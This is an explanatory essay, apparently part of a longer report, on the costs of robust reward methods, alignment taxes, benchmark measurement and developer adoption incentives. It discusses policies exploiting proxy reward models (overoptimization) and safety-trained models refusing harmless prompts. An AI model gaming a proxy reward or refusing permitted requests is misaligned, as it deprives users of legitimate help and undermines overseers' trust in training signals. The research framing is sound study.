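### A benchmark with a 0.5-billion-parameter model

Wang and colleagues compared their method with others by training Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a language model with 0.5 billion parameters. The proxy was a reward model with about 184 million parameters, and the judge was a larger reward model that supplied the gold scores. They trained the proxy on 20,000 pairs of responses labeled by the judge. On 5,000 new pairs, the proxy and the judge preferred the same response 85.7% of the time.

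The baselines include two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a second network to predict how much reward to expect. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) drops that network and compares each response with others to the same prompt. Both robust methods are modifications of GRPO. The table gives averages over five random seeds, with gains measured from the starting model and read at the checkpoint where the judge's score peaked:

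| Method | Peak gold gain | Proxy gain at that point | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret-robust, spread bonus and growing budget | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32.5 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 38.8 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27.2 |
| Regret-robust, bonus to one response | 1.17 | 2.42 | 29.1 |
| Ensemble, variance penalty | 1.00 | 2.66 | 36.2 |
| Ensemble, mean | 0.94 | 2.55 | 33.3 |
| Value-robust | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33.3 |

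Compared with ordinary GRPO training, value robustness had a true cost of 0.48, more than a third of GRPO's gain. Two other methods for reducing overoptimization had true costs of 0.96 and 0.87. The best version of regret robustness had a true cost of −0.16, and it was the only version of any method tested that outperformed GRPO.

The value-robust policy and the best regret-robust policy had almost the same proxy gain and KL divergence, but the judge's scores differed by 0.64. In the three-response example, value robustness does worse because it gives up more proxy reward, which cannot explain the difference here. The two methods must have led the model to responses that the proxy scored about equally but the judge scored differently, and the theory does not predict this.

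The lead over GRPO is also less secure than the lead over value robustness. Wang and colleagues show the spread between seeds as shaded bands on a graph. With five seeds per method, a difference of 0.16 is statistically significant only if the standard deviation between runs is below about 0.11. The winning version was also tuned over 20 combinations of budget and temperature, while the paper describes no similar search for GRPO, PPO or the variance penalty. The simpler version, which gives the whole bonus to one response, did worse than PPO.

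Wang and colleagues also used the judge for tuning. They propose setting the starting budget from the measured gap between the proxy's scores and the judge's, and choosing the remaining settings by the judge's scores on held-out prompts. They never trained the policy directly on the judge's scores, but a developer who had such a judge could use it to improve the proxy or to stop training at the peak. Without a judge, the developer would have to guess the budget. The 1.43 figure therefore shows what regret robustness can achieve with a well-chosen budget.

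### Why ensembles lost in 2026 and won in 2023

The variance-penalized ensemble gained 0.27 less than GRPO in this benchmark. But with noisy labels, Coste and colleagues found in 2023 that cautious ensembles matched or beat the average single reward model at every KL penalty strength they tried. Two differences between the studies might explain the conflict.

The 2026 table gives peak scores, while Coste and colleagues compared final scores after 3,000 training steps. Final scores favour methods that prevent overoptimization. The mean ensemble helps test this explanation because it involves no caution that could lower its peak. Averaging five models as good as the single proxy should produce a peak at least roughly as high, but the peak was 26% lower than GRPO's, so the choice of checkpoint cannot be the full explanation.

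The other candidate explanation is the quality of the single proxy. A more accurate proxy leaves an ensemble less to correct. When Wang and colleagues repeated their comparison with a proxy that agreed with the judge on 95.2% of pairs, the methods' results differed less. With one that agreed on 73.6%, overoptimization was more severe and the results differed more. The reward models of Coste and colleagues were only 60–75% accurate, which fits this pattern, although the figures are not quite comparable because if a quarter of the validation labels are wrong, even a perfect model scores only 75%. But a better proxy should only shrink an ensemble's lead towards zero, so it doesn't explain why the ensemble did worse than the single model.

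The most likely reason is that the two studies built their ensembles differently. Coste and colleagues trained five copies of one reward model and compared the ensemble with the average result of those five. Wang and colleagues trained five different small models, such as DistilBERT and MiniLM, and compared the result with training on their larger 85.7% proxy, which was not in the ensemble. Any benefit from combining the small models therefore had to offset their being weaker than the proxy before it could show up in the comparison.

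The average of five small models could easily be less accurate than a single larger proxy. Suppose that the larger proxy's errors have a variance of 1 and each small model's errors have a variance of 3. If the small models' errors were independent, their average would have an error variance of only 0.6. With a correlation of 0.5 between them, the variance would be 1.8, which is higher than the larger proxy's. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that ensembles reduce the exploitation of reward errors, but also that the shortfall in true reward grows with the size of those errors. Both results can hold if averaging five weak models reduces their errors but still leaves them larger than those of a single strong model.

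This explanation also removes most of the conflict. In the 2026 benchmark, the variance penalty should be compared with the mean of the same five models, and it raised the peak from 0.94 to 1.00. Caution therefore slightly improved performance, as it did for Coste and colleagues when labels were noisy. The loss came from replacing the proxy with an ensemble of smaller models. Building the ensemble from five copies of the 85.7% proxy, or training a policy on each small model separately, would show how much of the 0.27 loss is due to weak members.

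The missing KL penalty is a less likely cause. Coste and colleagues also ran their comparison without one, and the cautious ensembles still had the best final scores.

### Evidence beyond one small model

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of the regret-robust result with a larger model or with human raters. The model in the benchmark is tiny by current standards and wrote responses of at most 128 tokens. An agent's output can be hundreds of times longer, which makes the probabilities of whole responses differ by even larger factors. The practical bonus would therefore be more likely to vanish.

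The judge also limits the evidence. It is a reward model trained on the same Anthropic preference data that supplied the prompts, and it labelled the comparisons used to train the proxy. The benchmark therefore cannot detect any bias that the proxy learned from the judge. Human ratings of the GRPO and regret-robust models at their peaks would be an easy first check, because they need no further training. A fuller replication would give GRPO the same number of tuning trials, set the budget without using the judge, and report final scores alongside the peaks.

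## Measuring the loss on capability benchmarks

Wang, Liu and Blanchet scored their regret-robust model with a learned judge, which cannot show whether the model also got worse at arithmetic or at following instructions. Developers check such things with capability benchmarks, which a program can usually mark. Many studies use them to estimate the alignment tax by subtracting the score after safety or preference training from the score before it:

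$$\text{tax}=B_{\text{before}}-B_{\text{after}}$$

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the tax by this formula. *SAVeR²* (2026) uses the same subtraction for reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, but counts any improvement as a tax of zero. Counting improvements as zero makes the average tax too high. If training had no real effect and the difference varied by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the average tax would still be 0.8 points.

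### Why the tax does not bound the cost of robustness

Let $B_0$ be the starting model's score, $B_N$ its score after training on the nominal objective, and $B_R$ its score after robust training. Then

$$B_0-B_R=(B_0-B_N)+(B_N-B_R)$$

Only the second bracket concerns robustness. The first is the tax of ordinary training, which can have either sign, so the total reveals neither the size nor the direction of the second:

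| | Start | Nominal training | Robust training | Tax of the robust model | Loss due to robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 70 | 62 | 66 | 4 | −4 |
| Case 2 | 60 | 68 | 64 | −4 | 4 |

In the first case, a researcher would report a 4-point loss for a method that saved 4 points. In the second, the method would appear to cause no loss.

Ordinary training can lower benchmark scores for several reasons. New training data can make a model forget what it knew. A model that refuses a harmless question gets no marks for it. A change of style can lose marks if the scoring program expects answers in a certain format, and badly chosen training examples can lower scores when better examples for the same purpose would not. These losses don't come from hedging over reward hypotheses, but a robust method can affect all of them. For example, a worst-case rule that keeps the model closer to its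 starting point may also reduce forgetting.

Standard benchmarks can also miss some losses. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, note that ordinary test questions rarely trigger a model's safety training. They instead used harmless prompts that look dangerous and had a language model judge which of two models' answers was more helpful. Even when both models answered, the judge often rated one answer higher, usually because it was more practical or more complete, so counting refusals would have missed the difference.

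### Methods that reduce forgetting

The prompt that Askell and colleagues tested in 2021, which lowered programming scores only for smaller models, left the weights unchanged. InstructGPT's training did change the weights, and its scores fell on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation. OpenAI's remedy was to mix pretraining text into reinforcement learning, which adds one term to the usual KL-penalized objective:

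$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_z\big[\log\pi(z)\big]$$

Here $z$ is a passage of pretraining text, and $\gamma$ sets the weight of the new term, which rewards the model for still predicting such text well. Adding this term reduced the benchmark losses but did not remove all of them.

Lin and colleagues later tried a cheaper remedy, which Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, summarize. It averages the weights $\theta$ of the model from before and after RLHF:

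$$\theta=\alpha\,\theta_{\text{after}}+(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{before}}$$

This takes no further training, and a developer can try many values of $\alpha$ in an afternoon.

Sun and colleagues compared both kinds of remedy with a third, orthogonal gradient projection. At each training step, the gradient $g$ of the safety loss gives the direction in which to change the weights. Their method also computes the gradient of the loss on a small set of general data, scales it to a length of one to get $u$, and removes the part of $g$ that lies along it:

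$$\tilde g=g-(g\cdot u)\,u$$

If $g=(3,4)$ and $u=(1,0)$, the update follows $(0,4)$. A small step leaves the general loss unchanged to first order, but it improves safety by 16 units instead of 25 at the same step size. Because this holds only for small steps, the method recomputes $u$ every few steps. It also holds only for the general data that the developer chose. Sun and colleagues used two such directions, one for helpfulness and one for truthfulness.

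They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 safety examples, first by imitation of safe answers and then by direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. StrongREJECT tests resistance to harmful requests. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, IFEval checks whether answers obey exact instructions, and GPQA has graduate-level science questions. Higher is better on all four:

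| Training | StrongREJECT | MMLU | IFEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 56.6 | 71.1 | 67.3 | 22.9 |
| Safety training | 99.9 | 69.0 | 43.3 | 26.9 |
| With weight averaging | 83.3 | 70.2 | 62.1 | 24.9 |
| With general data mixed in | 75.7 | 66.7 | 59.2 | 29.5 |
| With gradient projection | 94.5 | 70.0 | 57.7 | 28.0 |

Plain safety training lowered scores by 2 points on MMLU and 24 on IFEval, and raised them by 4 on GPQA. Weight averaging recovered the most instruction-following but lost more than a third of the safety gain. Projection kept most of the safety gain and recovered more than half of the loss on IFEval. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, however, projection cut the IFEval loss from 12.4 points to 0.4 but raised the MMLU loss from 1.4 to 2.9.

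Sun and colleagues also report an average gain over ten benchmarks, including safety tests. For the Llama model, this gain was 19.7% with plain safety training and 33.0% with projection. These figures match the mean of the percentage changes in the published scores. That mean gives great weight to SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, because the starting model answered only 1.9% of them correctly. Plain safety training lowered this score to 0.3%, while projection raised it to 3.3%. The difference adds 15.8 points to projection's advantage in average gain, more than the whole advantage of 13.2 points. Without SimpleQA, plain safety training would have the higher average, 31.4% against 28.6%. Sun and colleagues advise readers to rely on the individual scores, and the effect of SimpleQA on the average is a good reason to do so.

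### How much depends on the safety data

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured some of the largest losses in *Safety Tax*. They trained s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, on 1,000 safety examples for five passes. One dataset, DirectRefusal, pairs each harmful question with a short, fixed piece of reasoning and a refusal. The other, SafeChain, has long reasoning before the answer.

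| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4% |
| DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8% |
| SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8% |

The average loss was 31 points with one dataset and 7 with the other. The SafeChain result contradicts the SafeChain paper, which reported gains on some benchmarks. Part of that result comes from very few questions, because AIME 2024 has 30 problems and a 10-point loss is three of them.

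A larger loss of capability does not always come with more safety. Huang and colleagues also used SafeChain on LIMO-32B, another reasoning model. Its GPQA score fell by 8 points, while its share of harmful answers rose from 29.5% to 30.5%. On a third model, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the GPQA loss was only 1 point. SafeChain's examples came from a larger model of the same family, so Huang and colleagues suspected that examples resembling a model's own writing do less damage.

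Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, tested this idea on s1.1-7B. They asked the model to restate the reasoning and the answer of each safety example in its own words, and kept the original wherever the new version was too long or commented on the task instead of doing it. They then trained the model on the result. Before safety training, it averaged 57.8 on four reasoning benchmarks. The next table shows how far that average fell, with the average score on three safety tests:

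| Safety dataset | Tax, original examples | Tax, rewritten examples | Safety, original | Safety, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 39.3 | 9.1 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| STAR-1 | 17.1 | 13.7 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
| R1-ACT | 36.7 | 15.5 | 98.4 | 98.4 |

Rewriting the DirectRefusal examples in a different form removed three-quarters of the capability loss and lowered safety by about 3 points. A study that compared a nominal method trained on the original examples with a robust method trained on the rewritten ones would wrongly attribute a 30-point gain to robustness.

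The test conditions also matter. Xie and colleagues allowed 5,000 tokens (word fragments) for reasoning and answer together. Before any safety training, s1.1-7B scored 28.7 under that limit on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, while an ordinary chat model of the same size scored 57.4. The limit may have stopped s1.1-7B before it finished reasoning and gave an answer. If so, part of any change in score after safety training reflects how much the model writes rather than how well it reasons.

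### How much depends on the benchmark

Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, varied the strength of alignment within a single model. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on conversations and then trained one added layer on preference comparisons. To choose each next token, the model combines the scores $h$ that it computes with and without this layer:

$$\lambda\,h_{\text{aligned}}+(1-\lambda)\,h_{\text{ref}}$$

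A strength $\lambda$ of 0 switches the preference training off, and 1 gives the model as trained. A strength of 2 extrapolates beyond the training, and approximates what training with half the KL penalty would have produced. GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, reacted far more than MMLU did:

| Strength | MMLU | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.4 | 82.2 | 56.4 |
| 1 | 70.4 | 72.7 | 58.4 |
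| 2 | 69.3 | 65.5 | 61.1 |

At a strength of 2, the score falls by 2 points on MMLU and 17 on GSM8K. At the strength Zhu and colleagues used in training, it falls by 1 point and 9.5 points. The score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, improves throughout. The average loss at a strength of 2 is 4.7 points over the three benchmarks, but excluding TruthfulQA doubles it to 9.4.

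The loss also depends on the starting model. With Llama-3.1-8B, the MMLU score hardly changed. The GSM8K score rose by 3.6 points at a strength of 1, but was 2.3 points below its starting value at a strength of 2.

Zhu and colleagues also traced one loss to a gap in the preference data, which contained only single-turn conversations. As they increased the strength, the Qwen model got better at the first turn of a conversation, but its score on the second turn fell from 7.0 to 5.6 out of ten. When they gave the model a second pass over multi-turn conversations before the preference training, the second-turn drop shrank from 1.4 points to 0.1. Changing the reward rule would therefore have been the wrong remedy for this loss.

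Small differences in score need to be tested because they can arise by chance. If exactly one of two models is right on 10% of GSM8K's 1,319 questions, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in their scores extends about 1.7 points either side. At the same rate on MMLU, which has about 14,000 questions, it extends about half a point. These intervals apply to two particular trained models and leave out the variation between training runs, which can be larger. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review by Bean and colleagues of 445 articles on benchmarks, of which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. It also cites an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks, in which the best models' scores were close together on 29. A one-point difference between two strong models on such a benchmark means little.

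### Studies that found little or no loss

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) intervened before any preference training. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens. For one model, they added synthetic documents, making up about 1% of the data, in which AI systems behave well in high-stakes situations. They tested the models on questions that offered one aligned and one misaligned action. Adding the documents reduced the share of misaligned choices from 45% to 9%, and from 40% to 6% on questions with no matching documents.

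The average score on seven capability benchmarks fell by at most 4 points, which Tice and colleagues call minimal. Whether that is minimal depends on the use, and Sun and colleagues' plain safety training lowered MMLU scores by only 2 points. Tice and colleagues' comparison is unusually clean because their models differed only in the documents about AI they were trained on. Each run took about 20,000 hours on H100 graphics processors, which explains why few researchers make such comparisons.

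Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2025), in *QA-LIGN*, found no loss. They started from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and little safety training, taught it to draft, criticize and revise its answers, and then trained it for 100 steps on 1,600 harmful prompts. Accuracy on GSM8K rose by 4.09%, and scores on tests of common sense and school science stayed level or improved.

Their reward is the closest in this literature to a worst-case rule. A language model marks each answer against a list of 167 questions, sorted into small groups. Each group gets the lowest mark within it, and the groups are averaged into scores for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The base reward is then

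$$r=\min\Big(s_{\text{harmless}},\ \frac{s_{\text{helpful}}+s_{\text{honest}}+s_{\text{harmless}}}{3}\Big)$$

An answer with scores of 0.8 for helpfulness, 0.9 for honesty and −0.5 for harmlessness averages 0.4 but gets a reward of −0.5.

Dineen and colleagues' results do not show that taking minimums leaves capability unharmed. Their reward takes the minimum over criteria that the developer wants met together, whereas a worst-case rule for an uncertain objective takes it over rival accounts of what people want. A DPO model trained for 800 steps, with no minimum in its objective, came within 0.15% of the same GSM8K accuracy, so the improvement did not require their reward. Practice at revising answers may also have helped with mathematics. Their comparisons changed the algorithm along with the reward, and none replaced the minimums with averages while keeping everything else the same.

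### The missing twin

All these figures depend on which model counts as "before". Sun and colleagues write their formula for a pretrained model, but their experiments start from models that had already had instruction and safety training. They therefore measured the tax of one more round. Huang and colleagues' results permit two baselines. Their reasoning model grew out of an ordinary chat model that averaged 40.8 on the same tests:

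| Safety data | Tax against the reasoning model | Tax against the earlier chat model |
|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 30.9 | 8.3 |
| SafeChain | 7.1 | −15.6 |

The first column answers the question of what safety training did. The second combines that with everything the model gained from reasoning training.

For released models, the first column is usually unavailable. Companies rarely publish a version that differs only in lacking safety training, and a pretrained base model also lacks training in how to hold a conversation. Yoon and colleagues point out that the safety data are generally secret too, so outsiders can't rebuild the missing version. They compared each released model with an approximation of the same model without safety training, then checked the method on a pair of models they trained themselves.

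Both models in the pair started from Qwen3-8B-Base and learned from the same 60,000 instructions in six languages. One then got 20,000 more ordinary instructions, and the other got 20,000 English safety examples. The table gives the percentage of harmless prompts on which the judge preferred the model without safety training, along with the stand-in's result for the larger Qwen3-32B:

| Language | Trained pair, 8B | Released model and stand-in, 32B |
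|---|---|---|
| English | 57.9 | 57.4 |
| Chinese | 41.5 | 55.6 |
| Average of four other languages, including Chinese | 41.6 | 47.9 |

The measured loss is largest in English with both methods, but their estimates for Chinese differ by 14 points. Yoon and colleagues attribute this difference to extra Chinese safety training in the released model, which is plausible but hard to confirm while the training recipe is secret. The agreement between the methods is stronger evidence that the loss is largest in English than it is for any single figure. Even the trained twins differ in two ways, because one was trained on more safety examples and fewer ordinary ones.

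### An experiment that isolates the loss

The right baseline for measuring the performance lost to robustness is a model given the same training with the nominal reward rule, rather than an untreated model. Anyone who can train the robust model can also train this baseline. Coste and colleagues came close to this comparison in 2023, when they compared the mean and the minimum of the same five reward models, but they scored the results with a gold model instead of capability benchmarks.

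The experiment needs one starting checkpoint and five reward models fitted to the same comparisons. The nominal arm rewards each response with the mean of its five scores, while the robust arm uses the minimum or whichever other robust rule the developer is considering. All five models score every response in both arms, so the computation is equal. Both arms should also use the same prompts, number of training steps, number of tuning trials and random seeds. They should use the same remedy for forgetting, if any, because using gradient projection in only one arm could shift IFEval scores by 12 points or more.

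A minimum can give a narrower range of rewards than a mean. With the same KL penalty, the robust model would then stay closer to the starting checkpoint and forget less. A developer should therefore run the robust arm twice, once with the same penalty and once with the penalty adjusted to reach the same KL divergence as the model trained on the mean. The first run measures the full effect of switching from the mean to the minimum, and the second removes the part that comes from staying closer to the checkpoint.

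The researchers then run both models on the same capability tests, chosen in advance, and report each result separately. MMLU alone would have missed most of the loss that Zhu and colleagues found, so the tests should include multi-step mathematics and instruction-following. For each test, the researchers should also count refusals and answers that hit the length limit, because these lower the score without any loss of knowledge.

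True preference should be measured separately, by people who supplied none of the training labels and do not know which model wrote which answer. They should judge more than the qualities that training targeted. Chen and Shen (2026) found in *Value Alignment Tax* that interventions with similar gains on a target value could differ in how strongly they linked changes in other values to one another, which a test of the target alone would not reveal. The prompts should include one set typical of real use and another on which the five reward models disagree. The two rules will often choose similar answers on typical prompts, so a small sample of those prompts could miss both the harm and the benefit of caution.

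Suppose that the experiment gives these results:

| | Start | Mean rule | Minimum rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 82 | 73 | 75 |
| Preferred by people, typical prompts | – | 53% | 47% |
| Preferred by people, disputed prompts | – | 40% | 60% |

The minimum rule scores 2 points higher on GSM8K than its mean-rule counterpart, although the usual calculation shows a 7-point loss. Its actual disadvantage is slightly lower quality on typical prompts. If disputed prompts make up less than about 23% of use, people prefer the mean rule's answers overall. The typical-prompt result is also harder to establish, because an 80% chance of detecting a 53–47 preference requires about 2,200 comparisons.

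A pilot experiment could use Dineen and colleagues' set-up but replace the minimums in their reward with averages. This needs no new prompts or labels, and a university group could afford 100 training steps on an 8-billion-parameter model. The result would show the effect of taking a minimum over agreed criteria. The same code could then be run with five rival reward models in place of the list of questions.

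## Deciding whether the cost blocks adoption

A developer who has run the paired experiment knows how many points robust training loses on each benchmark. Budgets and release schedules aren't measured in benchmark points, so the developer still has to convert the loss into computing power, time and money before comparing it with the harm the method prevents.

### From benchmark points to computing power

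*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) compares improvements by their compute-equivalent gain. For a model with some enhancement, such as access to a web browser, the paper estimates how much training compute a model without it would need to reach the same score. The gain is that amount divided by the training compute the enhanced model used. The same ratio can measure a loss. If a robust method needs 1.5 times the training compute to match its nominal counterpart, its compute-equivalent loss is 1.5.

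Finding the ratio directly means training several models of different sizes. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, offer a shortcut. They fitted a single capability number for each of 179 models to 1,324 benchmark scores, using the formula

$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(A-D)}}$$

where $A$ is the model's capability, $D$ the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha$ a slope that differs between benchmarks. They then related capability to training compute $F$:

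$$A=k\ln F+b$$

Three families of Llama models gave an average $k$ of 0.168.

Suppose the nominal model scores 50% on a benchmark and its robust counterpart scores 46%, which matches the largest average loss that Tice and colleagues found. The difference in $\alpha(A-D)$ is $\ln(0.54/0.46)$, or about 0.16. If the benchmark's slope $\alpha$ is 2, the robust model is 0.08 units less capable, and closing that gap takes $e^{0.08/0.168}$, or about 1.6, times the training compute.

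This answer depends heavily on the inputs. A slope of 1 would raise the ratio to 2.6, and a slope of 4 would lower it to 1.3. At a slope of 2, the values of $k$ from the Llama families, which ranged from 0.12 to 0.20, give ratios from 1.9 down to 1.5. The ratio also depends on the starting score. A fall from 90% to 86% on the same benchmark is a loss of 0.19 units, and recovering it would take 3.1 times the compute.

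Davidson and colleagues warn that a gain on one benchmark does not imply a general gain. They estimate that InstructGPT's training improved instruction following by more than a 3,900-fold increase in compute would have, but brought no improvement on many other language tests. Losses can also be limited to particular tasks.

A developer may also be able to recover the lost score with less compute than a larger training run would take. Most of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and the fine-tuning they needed typically took less than 1% of the original training compute. But the developer could usually apply the same enhancement to the nominal model, which would restore the gap.

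### From points to months and revenue

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, publishes a capability score of the same kind on a different scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 appear on both scales, and their scores imply that one unit is about 24 index points. The robust model in the example is therefore about 1.9 points behind. How long that takes to make up depends on how fast the best models are improving:

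| Pace of the best models | Time to gain 1.9 points | Points lost per month of delay |
|---|---|---|
| 6 points a year (models without reasoning training) | 3.8 months | 0.5 |
| 14 points a year (reasoning models since September 2024) | 1.6 months | 1.2 |
| 27 points a year (1.9 times as fast) | 0.9 months | 2.2 |

The 1.9 comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of one company. Staff of METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, spent eleven weeks working at Anthropic. They estimated that the company's benchmark index had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times its pace from March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across different ways of analysing the data. The estimate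 falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Epoch AI's trend for the best released models shows no such acceleration and is a straight line from September 2024 to June 2026. Part of the difference may come from unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding Anthropic's recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. A developer who judges rivals by their released models may therefore misjudge how many months behind a robust method would leave it.

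When progress is faster, developers should find it easier to accept a method that loses a few points and harder to accept one that takes extra weeks. A robust model that scores 1.9 points lower catches up in under a month at the fastest pace in the table, compared with almost four months at the slowest. But a method that adds three weeks to training or testing puts the developer 1.5 points behind at the fastest pace and only 0.3 points behind at the slowest.

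These conversions leave out a possible feedback effect, in which a robust model that is worse at research also slows work on its successor. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic. To avoid slowing its research, a developer might use the robust method only on the models it sells. The models that do the research would then lack any protection the method provides.

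The pace of progress also varies between kinds of task. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, but those three consist mainly of mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. It found no sign of acceleration on the fourth, a set of machine-learning tasks that allowed only five attempts and no outside tools. Uncertainty about the objective matters most where answers are hard to check, and for such tasks there is little evidence on how many months of progress a given performance loss represents.

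The loss is even harder to express in money. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that frontier AI companies' revenue, excluding Gemini, grew 4.7-fold in 2025 and has grown at an annualized rate of eightfold so far in 2026. If a company's revenue grows eightfold a year, delaying its whole growth path by 1.6 months leaves revenue 25% lower on any given date. A 1.9-point loss would rarely reduce revenue that much, because sales also depend on prices, available chips and customers' habits. The 90% interval for a leading model's index score is about six points wide, so many customers would not notice a 1.9-point difference. A developer can get a better figure by serving the robust model to a random group of customers and comparing how much they use and pay with the figures for other customers.

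Running costs are simpler to convert. If serving a model costs half of its revenue, a safeguard that adds 10% to the computation for each answer costs another five cents per dollar of revenue.

### A rule for adoption

Suppose that a developer has expressed everything in the same unit, such as millions of dollars. Let $p$ be the probability that the objective is wrong in a way that matters, $L$ the harm that the robust method would then avoid, $s$ the share of that harm the developer would bear, and $C$ the private cost of the method. A developer who looks only at its own expected gains and losses adopts the method if

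$$p\times L\times s>C$$

With $p=0.05$, $L=100$, $s=0.4$ and $C=3$, the developer expects to save $psL=2$ at a cost of 3, so it does not adopt the method. Society would save $pL=5$ at the same cost. The developer would adopt if the cost fell below 2 or its share of the loss rose above 60%. With its share at 40%, the developer rejects a method that would benefit society whenever the cost is between 2 and 5.

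The harm avoided is usually less than the harm a wrong objective could cause. If all members of an ensemble share an error, the ensemble avoids none of the harm from it, so $L$ is zero for that error and the ensemble fails the test even if its cost is very small. A lower proxy reward adds to the developer's private cost only if users notice the difference or it shows up in benchmark results.

The file-clearing assistant from the earlier sections shows how the share of harm a developer bears can reverse its decision. Choosing Mixed over Bold saves 220 points if Keepsake is true, which has a 5% probability, so the expected saving is 11 points. The other two hypotheses reduce this by 5, leaving customers 6 points better off on average with Mixed. But a developer will choose Bold if it bears all of the other gains and losses but less than 45% of the harm from deleted files.

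### When a rival does not adopt

Now suppose the developer has a rival of equal size that does not use the robust method, and customers worth 3 would leave for the rival's slightly better product. The developer's private cost of adopting alone rises to 6. Society's cost is still 3, because the rival gains the customers the developer loses. But those customers lose the protection, so if they are a quarter of the developer's customers, the expected harm avoided falls from 5 to 3.75.

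Even a developer that bore all of the harm would not adopt the method first, since it would avoid 5 in harm and lose 6. If both companies have adopted and one drops the method, it saves 3 in costs and wins customers worth 3, but is exposed to harm on 125% of its original business. Keeping the method is better only if the developer bears more than 96% of the harm. If each company's share is above 60%, both would rather be bound by a rule that makes both adopt than have neither adopt. A developer whose share is between 60% and 96% therefore has good reason to ask for regulation while declining to adopt alone.

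*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a more extreme contest. Each of $n$ teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$ and chooses a safety level $z$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI, which succeeds with probability $z$ and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at $1-e$, where $e$ is the enmity between teams.

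Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount $\epsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\epsilon/\mu$, and winning instead of losing is worth $ze$. The extra risk of disaster matters only if the team would have won anyway, which has probability $1/n$. Teams stop cutting safety when these effects balance:

$$\frac{ze}{\mu}=\frac1n\qquad\text{so}\qquad z=\frac{\mu}{en}$$

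or at full safety if this is above 1. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the cases in which teams know their own capability or everyone's. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | $\mu$ | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
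| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Teams cut safety even though a disaster would fully harm every one of them, because caution makes them more likely to lose. They cut more when they know where they stand, since a team that knows it is weak has more reason to gamble, and a leader can't be very cautious without risking its lead if it knows a rival is close behind.

In the model, halving the performance lost to safety has the same effect as doubling $\mu$. For two fully hostile teams, this lowers the probability of disaster from 67% to 42% when everyone's capability is public, which is a substantial reduction but still leaves a large risk.

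The assumptions fit a single race for a decisive prize. Companies that sell AI models today share a market and release new versions every few months, so losing a round does far less damage. In the race model, every team also has the same enmity and can set its safety level exactly.

Reducing the amount of performance that companies must give up for safety may not reduce the risk of disaster. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a model by Robert Trager, Paolo Bova and colleagues in which each company chooses a point on a curve between safety and performance. A safety breakthrough lowers the risk at every level of performance, so companies can use it to increase performance at the same risk as before. Suppose a system with a performance of 50 has a 10% chance of disaster, and a breakthrough cuts this to 5%. If companies then build systems with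 a performance of 70, which again have a 10% chance of disaster, the breakthrough has not reduced the risk.

This behaviour, called risk compensation, does not always cancel the benefit of a safety improvement. If companies already find more performance prohibitively expensive, they cannot trade the added safety for it, and risk falls. Careless companies are more likely to be in this position, so a small improvement may do the most good where developers care least about safety. For moderately careful developers, only the largest improvements are certain to reduce risk. Modeling Cooperation adds that a breakthrough can increase total risk, but only under restrictive assumptions.

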